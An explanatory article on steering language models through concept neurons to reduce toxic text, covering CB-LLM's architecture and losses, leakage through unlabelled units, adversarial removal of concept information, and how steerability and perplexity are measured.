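# Steering language models through concept neurons to reduce toxic text

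## What concept neurons and steering are

A concept neuron is a unit inside a neural network whose activation, the number it outputs, rises and falls with one idea that a person can name, such as sport, praise or insult. Steering a language model through such a unit means changing that number while the model writes, so that the text contains more or less of the idea. Researchers have tried this with topics, sentiment and toxic language. For toxic language, they hope that turning down a few units will make a model less abusive without making its prose worse.

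### From text to the next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which uses the current position alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the outputs of these two blocks. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

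After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a large matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

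Suppose the text so far is "You are such an" and the vocabulary has three entries, with logits of 2 for "idiot", 1 for "angel" and 0 for "expert". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 66.5% for "idiot", 24.5% for "angel" and 9.0% for "expert". Adding one to a logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7, so a modest change inside the network can alter the text a great deal.

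### Neurons and interventions

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that each neuron in a feed-forward block has two sets of weights. One determines which patterns in the incoming vector activate the neuron. The other is a fixed direction, which the block adds to the vector in proportion to the neuron's activation. The model also computes the logits from the final vector by multiplying and adding, so (leaving aside a normalisation step) every neuron contributes its activation times a fixed weight directly to each token's logit.

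An intervention overwrites an activation, multiplies it or adds something to it during generation. In the example, suppose a single insult neuron with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the logit of 2 for "idiot", and the rest of the network contributes 0.5. Halving the activation lowers the logit to 1.25 and the probability of "idiot" from 66.5% to 48.4%. Setting the activation to zero lowers the probability to 30.7%, not to zero, because the softmax gives every token some probability and the other units still favour the insult. In a real network, later layers take the altered vector as their input, so an edit also has indirect effects that can't be determined from one neuron's weights.

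Ferrando and colleagues explain why single neurons might represent meaningful properties. In a purely linear network, one could rotate the intermediate vector and undo the rotation in the next step without changing the output, so the individual coordinates would be arbitrary. A feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, so the same rotation would generally change the output. This makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with individual neurons, though a neuron may still respond to several unrelated things.

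The word "neuron" has a narrow and a wide sense. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for a value that has just passed through a non-linear function, and call any other single value a unit. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can refer to one dimension of any activation. Work on steering needs the wide sense because some methods edit the value before the non-linear function and others edit it after.

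### Perplexity

An intervention that removes insults by reducing the output to gibberish is useless, so experiments also need to measure how much an intervention damages the text. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is the inverse of the *n*-th root of the product of the probabilities the model gave to those tokens. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the last token had instead been an out-of-place one with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 20.

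Two papers use the same name for different experiments. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had a separate model score the text their steered model wrote. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) measured how much more surprising a fixed set of Wikipedia text became to the model after the edit. The first figure measures the quality of the output and the second measures the damage to the model's general command of language, so the two are not comparable.

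Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good writing. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) measured perplexity and had people rate fluency from 1 to 5. In one of their sentiment experiments, steering barely changed perplexity (42.1 before, 41.8 after), but the human rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79. Perplexity alone would not have revealed this drop in fluency.

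### Where concept neurons come from

Researchers obtain concept neurons in three ways, and a user who wants to inspect or change the output gets something different from each.

A developer can choose the concepts beforehand and train one unit for each on labelled examples. Sun and colleagues did this in CB-LLM, a language model whose concept units feed the logits through a single linear layer. The user knows in advance what each unit stands for, can see from the weights which tokens it makes more likely, and can steer the model by changing the unit's value. However, this approach requires a training run, and adding a concept that isn't on the original list, such as sarcasm, requires another.

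Other researchers search an existing model for neurons that already track the concept. Suau and colleagues scored neurons by how well their activations separated 500 toxic sentences from 2,000 non-toxic ones, then damped the highest-scoring "expert neurons" by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 1. This method needs no retraining and works on any model whose weights are available. It is less promising as an aid to inspection, because a neuron that separates toxic from non-toxic sentences may also respond to many other things, and damping it weakens those responses too.

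The remaining method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training needs no concept labels. People or another model name the items afterwards, based on the texts that activate them. This method produces a far longer list of candidate concepts than anyone would write by hand, and it leaves the original model unchanged. But the names are interpretations, and the reconstructed activations only approximate the original ones.

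### Early work

The best-known early concept neuron appeared in a model that nobody had trained to have one. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a type of language model that transformers have since displaced, to predict the next byte in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used its 4,096 units as input to a simple sentiment classifier. When they inspected which units the classifier relied on, they found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews correctly 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

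Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 throughout generation and got mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the classification result, because they give only a page of random samples and no count of how many came out as intended. They report that negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and one opens with "Great little item." They suspect the cause is the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. So a unit can detect an idea very well but control it less precisely. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes replacing the unit's value in the same way to mass-produce fake reviews with a chosen sentiment.

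PPLM, a method by Dathathri and colleagues, steers a language model without using a concept neuron. It pairs OpenAI's GPT-2 with either a small classifier for the desired attribute or a list of topic words. Before sampling each token, PPLM computes which direction the model's stored activations would have to move to make the attribute more likely, then moves them three to ten small steps that way. Unchecked, this produces nonsense that satisfies the classifier, so PPLM also pulls the output back towards that of the unmodified model. Combining this steering with generating several samples and keeping the best raised the share of texts that human raters judged on topic from 11.1% to 51.7%. Most of the gain came from shifting the activations, since picking the best of several unsteered samples reached only 15.8%.

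PPLM was also tested on toxicity, by moving the model's activations away from what a toxicity classifier detected. On prompts that an earlier study had optimised to provoke racist output, the toxic share fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts, each just the name of an ethnic or religious group, it fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. Toxicity was already low on these prompts, which are closer to what most users type, and the results were mixed. PPLM is slow because it needs extra passes through the model for every token. *Every picture tells a story* (2022) describes how later work replaced these passes with small trained modules inside the network.

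Training networks to represent chosen concepts came from image recognition. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of ordinary image networks to have one neuron per concept, and added a training penalty whenever a neuron's output differed from the human label for its concept. They used 10 concepts for knee x-rays, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and 112 for bird photographs, such as wing colour. The network made its final prediction from this layer alone, so a radiologist who saw that it had mistaken an artefact for a bone spur could correct that one value and get a revised grade. Koh and colleagues credit the basic scheme to work from 2009 that had been displaced by more accurate networks without such a layer. Their version removed most of this difference in accuracy. It was slightly better than a standard network on x-rays,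 and on birds the best variant misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

They also tested whether the concepts could be read out of a standard network after ordinary training. For the bird attributes, this gave an error of 9.3%, against about 3% for the networks with a concept layer. This is some evidence for building concepts in, at least for images.

Koh and colleagues also warn that if information can reach the output through a side channel that bypasses the concepts, a user can no longer edit one concept in isolation. This matters more for language than for identifying birds, because a language model with a concept layer needs a side channel to write at all. An x-ray grade may depend on ten concepts and little else, but the next word of a sentence depends on grammar, names, facts and everything said before, which no list of concepts can fully cover.

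### What counts as toxic, and what a model should do about it

Toxic text has no agreed definition. The most influential one comes from Perspective API, a scoring service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. According to Perspective API's *How it Works*, the service counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. It also scores other attributes, including insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks. The service will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

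*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, criticizes almost every part of this approach. Toxic comments do not reliably drive people away. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there. The definition also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions for labelling the training data accepted either. The service also scores short texts without their context. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) objects to that practice in general, arguing that harm arises in a situation and is not a property of the words themselves.

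*Combating Toxic Language* (2025) reports that the creators of the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark defined toxicity by intent. This definition avoids the question of who leaves, but it suits language models badly because their output has no author with an intent to establish. The instructions for AI judges in *Jagged Judges* (2026) offer a more practical refinement by exempting quotation for analysis, academic discussion and sincere questions about sensitive subjects.

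For steering experiments, toxic text can be defined as text that insults, threatens, demeans or harasses a person or group, or is otherwise abusive enough that a reasonable reader might quit the conversation. Merely quoting or discussing such language does not count. Hate speech is narrower, since it targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. Automatic scores only approximate this definition of toxicity, and they are weakest at distinguishing abuse from quotation or discussion of it, which depends on context.

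Reducing a model's toxic output differs from recognising toxic text, since a model might flag every insult in its input and still write insults of its own. Sun and colleagues designed their chatbot with separate concept neurons for these tasks. Two respond to whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and two others set whether the reply will be benign or toxic.

Refusing harmful requests is also different from avoiding toxic language. A model can answer a polite question about how to poison a neighbour in courteous prose that no toxicity classifier would flag, while another might refuse and insult the person who asked. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that use toxicity scores to measure a language model's safety without acknowledging this difference. If editing a concept neuron lowers the toxicity score, that is evidence about the wording of the output, but the model may be just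 as likely to answer harmful requests as before.

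## How concept neurons are built into a language model

A language model normally uses a single matrix to turn its final vector into logits. To build CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues took a pretrained model and added two layers side by side before this matrix: a concept bottleneck layer, whose units are the concept neurons, and an unsupervised layer, whose units have no assigned meaning.

In the main experiments, the pretrained part, called the backbone, is Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. Other versions use Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. Training takes roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone, so it takes much less computation than training a model with a concept layer from scratch, as the developers of Steerling-8B did.

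### From the backbone to the logits

AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories (world, sport, business and technology), makes a convenient example because CB-LLM needs only four concept neurons for it. At each position in a story, the backbone produces a vector *h* that represents the text so far. The concept bottleneck layer turns *h* into four numbers and passes them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The results are the activations *c* of the four concept neurons. The unsupervised layer turns the same vector *h* into a separate list of numbers, *s*. The final linear layer multiplies every number in both lists by a weight and adds up the products, once for each token in the vocabulary. For a token *v*, leaving out any constant term:

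logit(*v*) = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ · *W*(*j*, *v*) + Σₘ *s*ₘ · *U*(*m*, *v*)

Here *W*(*j*, *v*) is the weight from concept neuron *j* to the token, and *U*(*m*, *v*) is the weight from unlabelled unit *m*.

The ReLU sets negative activations to zero to keep them readable, so a concept is either absent or present to some degree. Without it, an activation of −3 on a "sport" neuron could mean that the text has nothing to do with sport, or that it is about some supposed opposite of sport.

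The activations change as the text goes on. In one review that Sun and colleagues show, the sentiment reading is neutral at "zero" and becomes strongly positive at "zero complaints".

After CB-LLM's concept layer, the model only multiplies the activations by weights and sums the results. Editing a concept neuron therefore changes each of the next token's logits by exactly the change in activation times the neuron's weight for that logit. An edit in the middle of a transformer would also affect the logits indirectly through the later layers. In CB-LLM, an edit has further effects only once the altered token becomes part of the input.

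### Why named concepts are not enough

If CB-LLM had only the four concept neurons, it would give nearly the same next-word probabilities after "Chicago beat the" and "Chicago beat the Expos by" in the same baseball report, even though the first needs a team name and the second needs a number. The sport neuron would be high at both points and the other three near zero, so the final layer would receive nearly the same four numbers. Adding more concepts would help only a little.

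Classification is much easier to do with concepts alone. Sun and colleagues also built text classifiers that have a concept layer but no unsupervised layer. One used 208 concepts for film reviews, such as an engaging plot or a lack of humour, and identified a review's sentiment correctly 94.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. It only had to choose between two answers, and the concepts covered most of what mattered for that choice.

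Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls a concept set incomplete when the input contains information about the correct answer that the concepts lack. Using an incomplete set can greatly reduce accuracy, even in image recognition. A network that identified bird species from 22 concepts alone reached 47.6% accuracy, while one that also had 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3%. Any list of concepts short enough for people to write will be far more incomplete for next-token prediction.

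### Leakage

The unlabelled units supply information that the concept neurons don't capture, but both take the same vector *h* as input, and *h* includes the story's topic. Information that a story is about sport can therefore reach the logits through the unlabelled units as well as through the concept neurons.

Suppose the right logit for "goal" at some point is 4. The sport neuron might contribute all 4, or it might contribute 0.2 while the unlabelled units contribute 3.8. Both arrangements give the same predictions, so training on text does not favor the first. But switching off the sport neuron lowers the logit to 0 in the first case and only to 3.8 in the second. The second case is an example of leakage, where concept information reaches the output through unlabelled units and editing the concept neuron has little effect. Sun and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, the final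 prediction might depend entirely on the unsupervised layer.

Leakage is easy to overlook because concept neurons can still detect concepts accurately, but accurate detection is no evidence that a neuron can control the output. Sun and colleagues trained CB-LLM with and without their countermeasure and measured how often the most active concept neuron matched the text's label. The two versions differed by less than half a percentage point on all four datasets. But on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the steerability score was 0.76 with the countermeasure and 0.21 without it.

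The size of the side channel also seems to matter. In Espinosa Zarlenga's image experiments, networks with a few unlabelled units still responded when someone corrected their concepts, but some networks with many such units almost stopped responding. Espinosa Zarlenga uses "leakage" more broadly, for any information beyond the concept labels, and argues that some of it is harmless and necessary. This is clearly right for grammar in CB-LLM, which the unlabelled units have to carry because no concept neuron does. Leakage becomes a problem when those units also carry information about a concept such as sport.

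### The five losses

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. CB-LLM's total loss is the sum of five terms. For simplicity, the table gives each formula for a single text, but training averages the first four terms over many texts.

| Loss | Formula | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | −log *q*(correct concept), with *q* = softmax(*c*) | Backbone and concept bottleneck layer |
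| Token loss | −(1/*ℓ*) Σᵢ log *P*(token *i*, given all earlier tokens), for a text of *ℓ* tokens | Backbone, concept bottleneck layer, unsupervised layer and final layer |
| Negative entropy loss | Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, with *p* = softmax(output of a linear classifier that reads *s*) | Unsupervised layer |
| Detection loss | −log *p*(correct concept), with the same *p* | The linear classifier |
| Elastic-net penalty | *λ* · [*α*‖*W*‖₁ + ½(1 − *α*)‖*W*‖₂²] | Weights from the concept neurons to the tokens |

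The concept loss trains each neuron to represent a particular concept. If all four AG News neurons are at zero, the softmax assigns each concept a probability of 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the story is about sport and the sport neuron rises to 5 while the others stay at zero, the probability of sport is 98% and the loss falls to 0.02. At an activation of 10 the loss is about 0.0001, so raising the activation further barely reduces this term.

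The token loss is the usual training objective of a language model, and *e* raised to the power of this loss is the model's perplexity on the text. The token loss trains nearly all of the model, including the concept neurons, so these neurons have to help predict words as well as identify the topic.

The elastic-net penalty keeps weights small in two ways. The first term, ‖*W*‖₁, adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push unimportant ones to exactly zero. The second, ‖*W*‖₂², adds up their squares and mainly shrinks large ones. The number *α* sets the balance between them, and *λ* sets the strength of the whole penalty. Sun and colleagues set *α* to 0.99 in their classifiers, so the penalty consists almost entirely of the first term. A concept neuron with few non-zero weights is easier to interpret, because a person can list the tokens it affects.

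However, the penalty applies to *W*, the weights from the concept neurons, but not to *U*, the weights from the unlabelled units. On its own, it probably encourages leakage, because the model can reduce the penalty by relying on the unlabelled units instead of the concept neurons. This is another reason the model needs the other two terms.

The negative entropy and detection losses work against each other, so they have to update different parts of the network. If the detection loss also changed the unsupervised layer, it would make concepts easier to find there, which is the opposite of the aim. The printed formula for the negative entropy loss also includes the backbone's parameters, but Sun and colleagues describe the loss as optimising the unsupervised layer.

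"Training the backbone" may not involve changing the model's original weights. The user cesun, in *cbllm-generation*, uploaded the trained model to the sharing site Hugging Face in a folder with "lora" in its name. LoRA is a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Using it would explain why the training takes so little compute.

### How the adversarial classifier works

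The detection loss trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer's outputs. The negative entropy loss changes that layer to make the classifier's prediction as even as possible across the concepts. With four concepts, a prediction of 25% each gives a negative entropy of −1.39, the lowest possible value, while a confident prediction of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% gives −0.17. The classifier and the unsupervised layer train at the same time. Once the classifier can find no more information about the concept in the layer's outputs, the model can easily carry that information only through the concept neurons. The developers discard the classifier after training.

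Aiming for an even prediction is better than aiming for a wrong one. With two concepts, if a classifier is wrong every time, reversing its answers identifies the correct concept every time. A prediction of 50% for each concept doesn't reveal which one is correct.

The unsupervised layer also has to help predict words, which makes it hard to keep topic information out of it. After "the striker scored a", the layer should make "goal" likely, but almost anything that singles out "goal" also reveals that the text is about sport. Ideally, the unlabelled units would narrow the choice to a few words from different topics, and the sport neuron would determine which of them is most likely. Real vocabularies don't divide up so neatly, so some topic information will probably remain in the unlabelled units unless the model predicts words less accurately.

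### What a linear classifier can miss

A linear classifier only adds up weighted evidence from individual units, so it cannot detect information that exists only in a combination of them. Suppose two unlabelled units each output 1 or −1, and the story is about sport when their outputs match and about business when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit averages zero for both topics. A linear classifier trained with the detection loss then does best by giving each topic 50%, which already minimizes the negative entropy loss.

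Information about the topic can still reach the text when the classifier is at chance. CB-LLM's final layer is linear, like the classifier, but it has many outputs, and the softmax that follows is not linear. Call the two units' outputs *s*₁ and *s*₂, and suppose the final layer gives "match" a logit of *s*₁ + *s*₂, "goal" −*s*₁ − *s*₂, "bank" *s*₁ − *s*₂ and "shares" *s*₂ − *s*₁. When both units output 1, the logits are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the two sports words together get 79% of the probability. When both output −1, the logits of "match" and "goal" swap, and the sports words again get 79%. When one unit outputs 1 and the other −1, the two business words together get 79%.

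This example is artificial, and CB-LLM's unsupervised layer may contain nothing like it. Freezing the trained layer and training a new nonlinear classifier on it would test this directly.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this kind of check on an earlier type of network. They trained it on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment, while an adversarial classifier tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's vectors. Chance accuracy was 50%. In the test on sentiment and race, the adversary ended up at 49.0%, so race seemed to have been removed completely, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors reached 56.0%. When the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier identified race correctly 63.1% of the time.

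The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, so it was more successful without being more powerful. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to keep that particular adversary from detecting the information, without removing everything a new classifier could detect. Larger adversaries, heavier weighting and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed the information completely.

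An adversary that performs at chance is therefore weak evidence that CB-LLM's unsupervised layer is free of concepts. CB-LLM's adversary is also weaker than theirs, which had a hidden layer, and its main task depends much more on the information being removed, since knowing that a story is about sport helps predict its next word more than knowing an author's age helps predict a tweet's sentiment. However, steering only requires the concept neurons to have more influence than whatever concept information remains, and the improvement on DBpedia shows that the adversarial training achieved a good deal of this.

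### Training the output layer to use the concepts

One can also train the output layer under intervention instead of removing concept information from the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga replaced the predicted concepts with their true values during training and added the network's resulting error to the loss. If the correct concept values are always available in the same place, reading them there is simpler for the network than encoding them again in the unlabelled units.

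With this extra term, even the bird network with 500 unlabelled units became highly responsive to corrections. Its output weights also became more like those of a network without a side channel. The two networks shared an average of 4.3 of the five most important units for each bird species, compared with 2.0 when the large network was trained without the extra term. These results are for images, where a correction has a definite right answer. The right next word is less clear after someone forces a story about banks to be about sport.

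Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can increase a network's error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when leakage appears to be under control. This can happen when each concept's information sits entirely in its own unit and the unlabelled units hold nearly everything else that matters. Roughly, the output layer has learned to use the predicted concepts and the unlabelled units together. An edit changes the concepts but not the unlabelled units, which can produce a combination that the output layer handles badly.

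They also found that training with all concepts corrected at once doesn't reliably prevent harm when a user corrects only some of them. Adding a penalty for further corrections that increased the error substantially reduced this harm. Their proof concerns prediction errors, not text, but steering CB-LLM has the same structure because the unlabelled units keep their values while the concept neuron changes.

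### Where the concept labels come from

Computing the concept loss requires a concept label for each training text. In the four main generation experiments, Sun and colleagues used the labels that came with the datasets: positive or negative for film reviews and Yelp reviews, four topics for AG News and 14 categories for DBpedia. They cut the three larger datasets to 100,000 texts each to save computing time. The labels are reliable but coarse. Each text gets exactly one, and the softmax in the concept loss trains that label's neuron to activate more strongly than the others, so a story about a football club's finances counts as either sport or business, not both.

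Finer concepts need more detailed labels, which Sun and colleagues generated automatically for their classifiers. They gave ChatGPT four example concepts for each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and asked it to list more. This produced 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. Having a language model check every concept against every text would have taken over 266 million queries for DBpedia alone.

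They scored concepts with a sentence embedding model instead of labelling texts with a language model. The embedding model turns text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A concept's score for a text is the dot product of their vectors, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in each and adding up the results. Scoring all the concepts for DBpedia's 560,000 texts took about 1.7 hours, while labelling just 1,000 of those texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

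A sentence can be close in meaning to a concept without expressing it. One of the film review sentences that most activated the neuron for "Clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint that a film's humour relies on "knees in the crotch". The neuron seems to have learned to recognise the topic of humour better than the quality of the humour.

To correct the scores, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero if it was negative or if the concept belonged to a different class from the text. A positive review can then never count as an example of "Overpriced". This raised classification accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average, but some of that gain is to be expected, because the correction uses the text's correct class to set the concept labels. The correction also makes some labels false. A negative review that praises the lobster and complains about the price gets a zero for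 "Amazing flavors". The neurons do not fully reproduce these errors, since the finished classifier's "Amazing flavors" neuron was active on a review much like this one.

Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, ranging from 3.47 for film reviews to 4.53 for AG News. A comparison model scored 2.75, but it had learned its concepts from only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset.

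Sun and colleagues note that the same scoring method could provide labels for a generation model, but their steering results for the four datasets rely on the dataset labels. Those results show that steering can work with a few broad concepts, but they provide much less evidence about whether it works with hundreds of narrow ones.

For toxicity, a developer might want separate neurons for insults, threats and slurs. A comment that quotes an insult to object to it would probably get a high "insult" score from the embeddings. The correction step would set this score to zero, but only if the labellers had marked the comment as non-toxic.

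### What a concept neuron does to a token

Suppose the sport neuron has a weight of 0.05 to the token "match", and someone raises its activation from 0 to 100. The logit of "match" rises by 100 × 0.05 = 5. Since the softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, the odds of "match" against any token to which the neuron has a weight of zero grow by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. If no other logit changes, a starting probability of 1% for "match" becomes 60%.

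| Activation | Added to the logit | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 200 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Because of this arithmetic, the final layer's weights can serve as an explanation. If the sport neuron has an activation of 8 at some point in a text, it adds 0.4 to the logit of "match". If the unlabelled units add 3, a user can see that the concept contributed to the score but that most of it came from those units. Sun and colleagues list the ten tokens with the strongest weights from each concept neuron, after removing tokens without a clear meaning. The listed tokens fit the concepts well.

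Only the differences between the sport neuron's weights affect the probabilities. If it had a weight of 0.05 to every token, raising it would add 5 to every logit and the probabilities would not change. The explanation also covers only the concept layer. It shows how the sport neuron affected the next word, but not why the neuron was active, which depends on the backbone's eight billion parameters.

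A test with the classifiers gives some idea of how well such explanations match what an edit does. Removing the "Overpriced" neuron changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, complained about high prices. This was an easier case than text generation because the classifiers have no unlabelled units that could carry the same information.

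A large activation strongly promotes "match" but can also make the text ungrammatical, because the neuron adds the same amount to the word's logit at every position where it has that activation, whether or not the word fits. If "match" would be ungrammatical at some position and has a probability of one in 100,000 there, an activation of 100 raises the probability to only 0.15%, so the unlabelled units still determine the grammar. An activation of 200 raises it to 18%, and the model will soon write an ungrammatical sentence.

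High activations also exaggerate small differences between weights. If "match" has a weight of 0.05 and "team" has 0.06, an activation of 8 raises the probability of "team" relative to "match" by a factor of only 1.08. At 100 the factor is 2.7, and at 500 it is 148. The probability concentrates on the few tokens with the highest weights, so the same tokens are the most likely at every position. Once they appear in the text, they become input for the next prediction and may make further repetition more likely.

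Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, saw this kind of breakdown in a related model. They had an optimiser choose the concept values solely to satisfy the model's own concept classifiers. The values it chose were three to seven times farther from those seen in training than values that worked. When they requested a negative bar review, one sample consisted almost entirely of the words "class", "kids" and "special", repeated. An AI judge rated 20 such texts and found none fluent. Nine were repetition loops or jumbled words, and the other eleven were grammatical but incoherent or off topic.

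Their model feeds the concept values into every layer of the network, where the distortion can grow from one layer to the next. It may therefore break more easily than CB-LLM, which passes the values through a single matrix. In CB-LLM, whether an activation is too large depends on the weights. An activation of 100 multiplies a token's odds by 148 if the weight is 0.05, and by 22,026 if the weight is 0.1.

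## How steerability is measured

To test whether CB-LLM's concept neurons control its output, Sun and colleagues had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, starting from the special token that opens every text. During generation, they held one concept neuron at an activation of 100 and all the others at 0. For AG News, they generated a batch of texts for each of the four topics, activating the sport neuron for sport, for example. A separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model RoBERTa, then assigned each text to one of the topics. The steerability score is the share of texts that the classifier assigns to the intended concept.

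The table below gives this score and two other measurements. Accuracy is the share of existing texts for which the most active concept neuron matches the label. Perplexity is measured on the generated texts using an unmodified Llama3-8B. SST2 is the set of film review sentences, and the comparison model is a Llama3-8B with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Measure | Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
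|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | CB-LLM | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| | CB-LLM without adversarial training | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| | Fine-tuned Llama3-8B | 0.969 | 0.985 | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| Steerability | CB-LLM | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| | CB-LLM without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Perplexity | CB-LLM | 116.22 | 13.03 | 18.25 | 37.59 |
| | CB-LLM without adversarial training | 59.19 | 12.39 | 17.93 | 35.13 |
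| | Fine-tuned Llama3-8B | 84.70 | 6.62 | 12.52 | 41.50 |

### Scores against chance

If the neurons had no effect, the model would write the same mixture of texts whichever neuron the program raised. Suppose 70% of its stories were about sport and 10% about each of the other three topics. It would succeed 70% of the time when the target was sport and 10% of the time for each other topic, which averages 25%. With equally many texts per class, the success rate expected by chance is one divided by the number of classes, however uneven the mixture. This gives 0.5 for SST2 and Yelp, 0.25 for AG News and about 0.07 for DBpedia.

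The scores are easier to compare as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect score:

| Dataset | Chance | Without adversarial training | Share of the distance | With adversarial training | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 14% | 0.82 | 64% |
| Yelp | 0.50 | 0.69 | 38% | 0.95 | 90% |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.52 | 36% | 0.85 | 80% |
| DBpedia | 0.07 | 0.21 | 15% | 0.76 | 74% |

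DBpedia has the lowest raw score with adversarial training, but SST2 has the weakest result once chance is taken into account.

Sun and colleagues call the steerability without adversarial training "close to the random generation". That is fair for SST2 and defensible for DBpedia, where the score is three times chance but covers only 15% of the distance. It is wrong for Yelp and AG News, where the neurons had a substantial effect without adversarial training. The training still helped a great deal on all four datasets.

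They describe the number of texts only as "multiple samples", so the margin of error is unknown. With 200 texts in total, for example, the standard error of a score near 0.5 would be about 0.035, and the 0.57 on SST2 would be only two standard errors above chance. An error of that size is far too small to explain the improvements from adversarial training.

The judge's mistakes probably don't explain most of the remaining failures either. In the classification experiments, a fine-tuned RoBERTa correctly labelled 95% of real AG News stories and 99% of real DBpedia entries. If the judge is about as accurate on generated text, perfectly steered DBpedia entries would score about 0.99, well above the actual 0.76. Perfectly steered Yelp reviews would score about 0.98, so a score of 0.95 leaves little room for improvement.

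The test is also easy. A model that has just trained on AG News will write a news story in one of four categories anyway, so the neuron only has to determine which. The prompt is empty, so it doesn't conflict with the target. A chatbot's concept neuron has to work while the model is answering a question, which may be about something else.

### The classifier as judge

Bing and Shao ran the original test script on the published Yelp model and got the same score, 0.950. This confirms the reported figure, but a different judge might have given another one. The RoBERTa judge was trained on the same collection of Yelp reviews as the model. If both have learned that a few words such as "delicious" indicate a positive review, the model can score well by producing those words, even if the review makes no sense.

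When an optimiser chose the concept values for their own model, its Yelp reviews broke down and had a perplexity of 432, compared with 17 when the values came from a real review. The RoBERTa judge still gave the broken reviews a steerability score of 0.916, almost as high as CB-LLM's. Another sentiment classifier gave them 0.500, which is chance level.

Bing and Shao attribute the high score to the judge's tendency to label damaged text as positive, but that can't be the whole explanation. A judge that always answered "positive" would score 1 on the texts meant to be positive and 0 on those meant to be negative, for an average of 0.5. The actual success rates were 1.00 and 0.83. A more likely explanation is that the damaged text still contained enough positive and negative words for the judge to recognise. The other classifier may be the one that gives every text the same label, since that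 would produce its score of exactly 0.500. Under either explanation, a score above 0.9 is not evidence that the text is readable.

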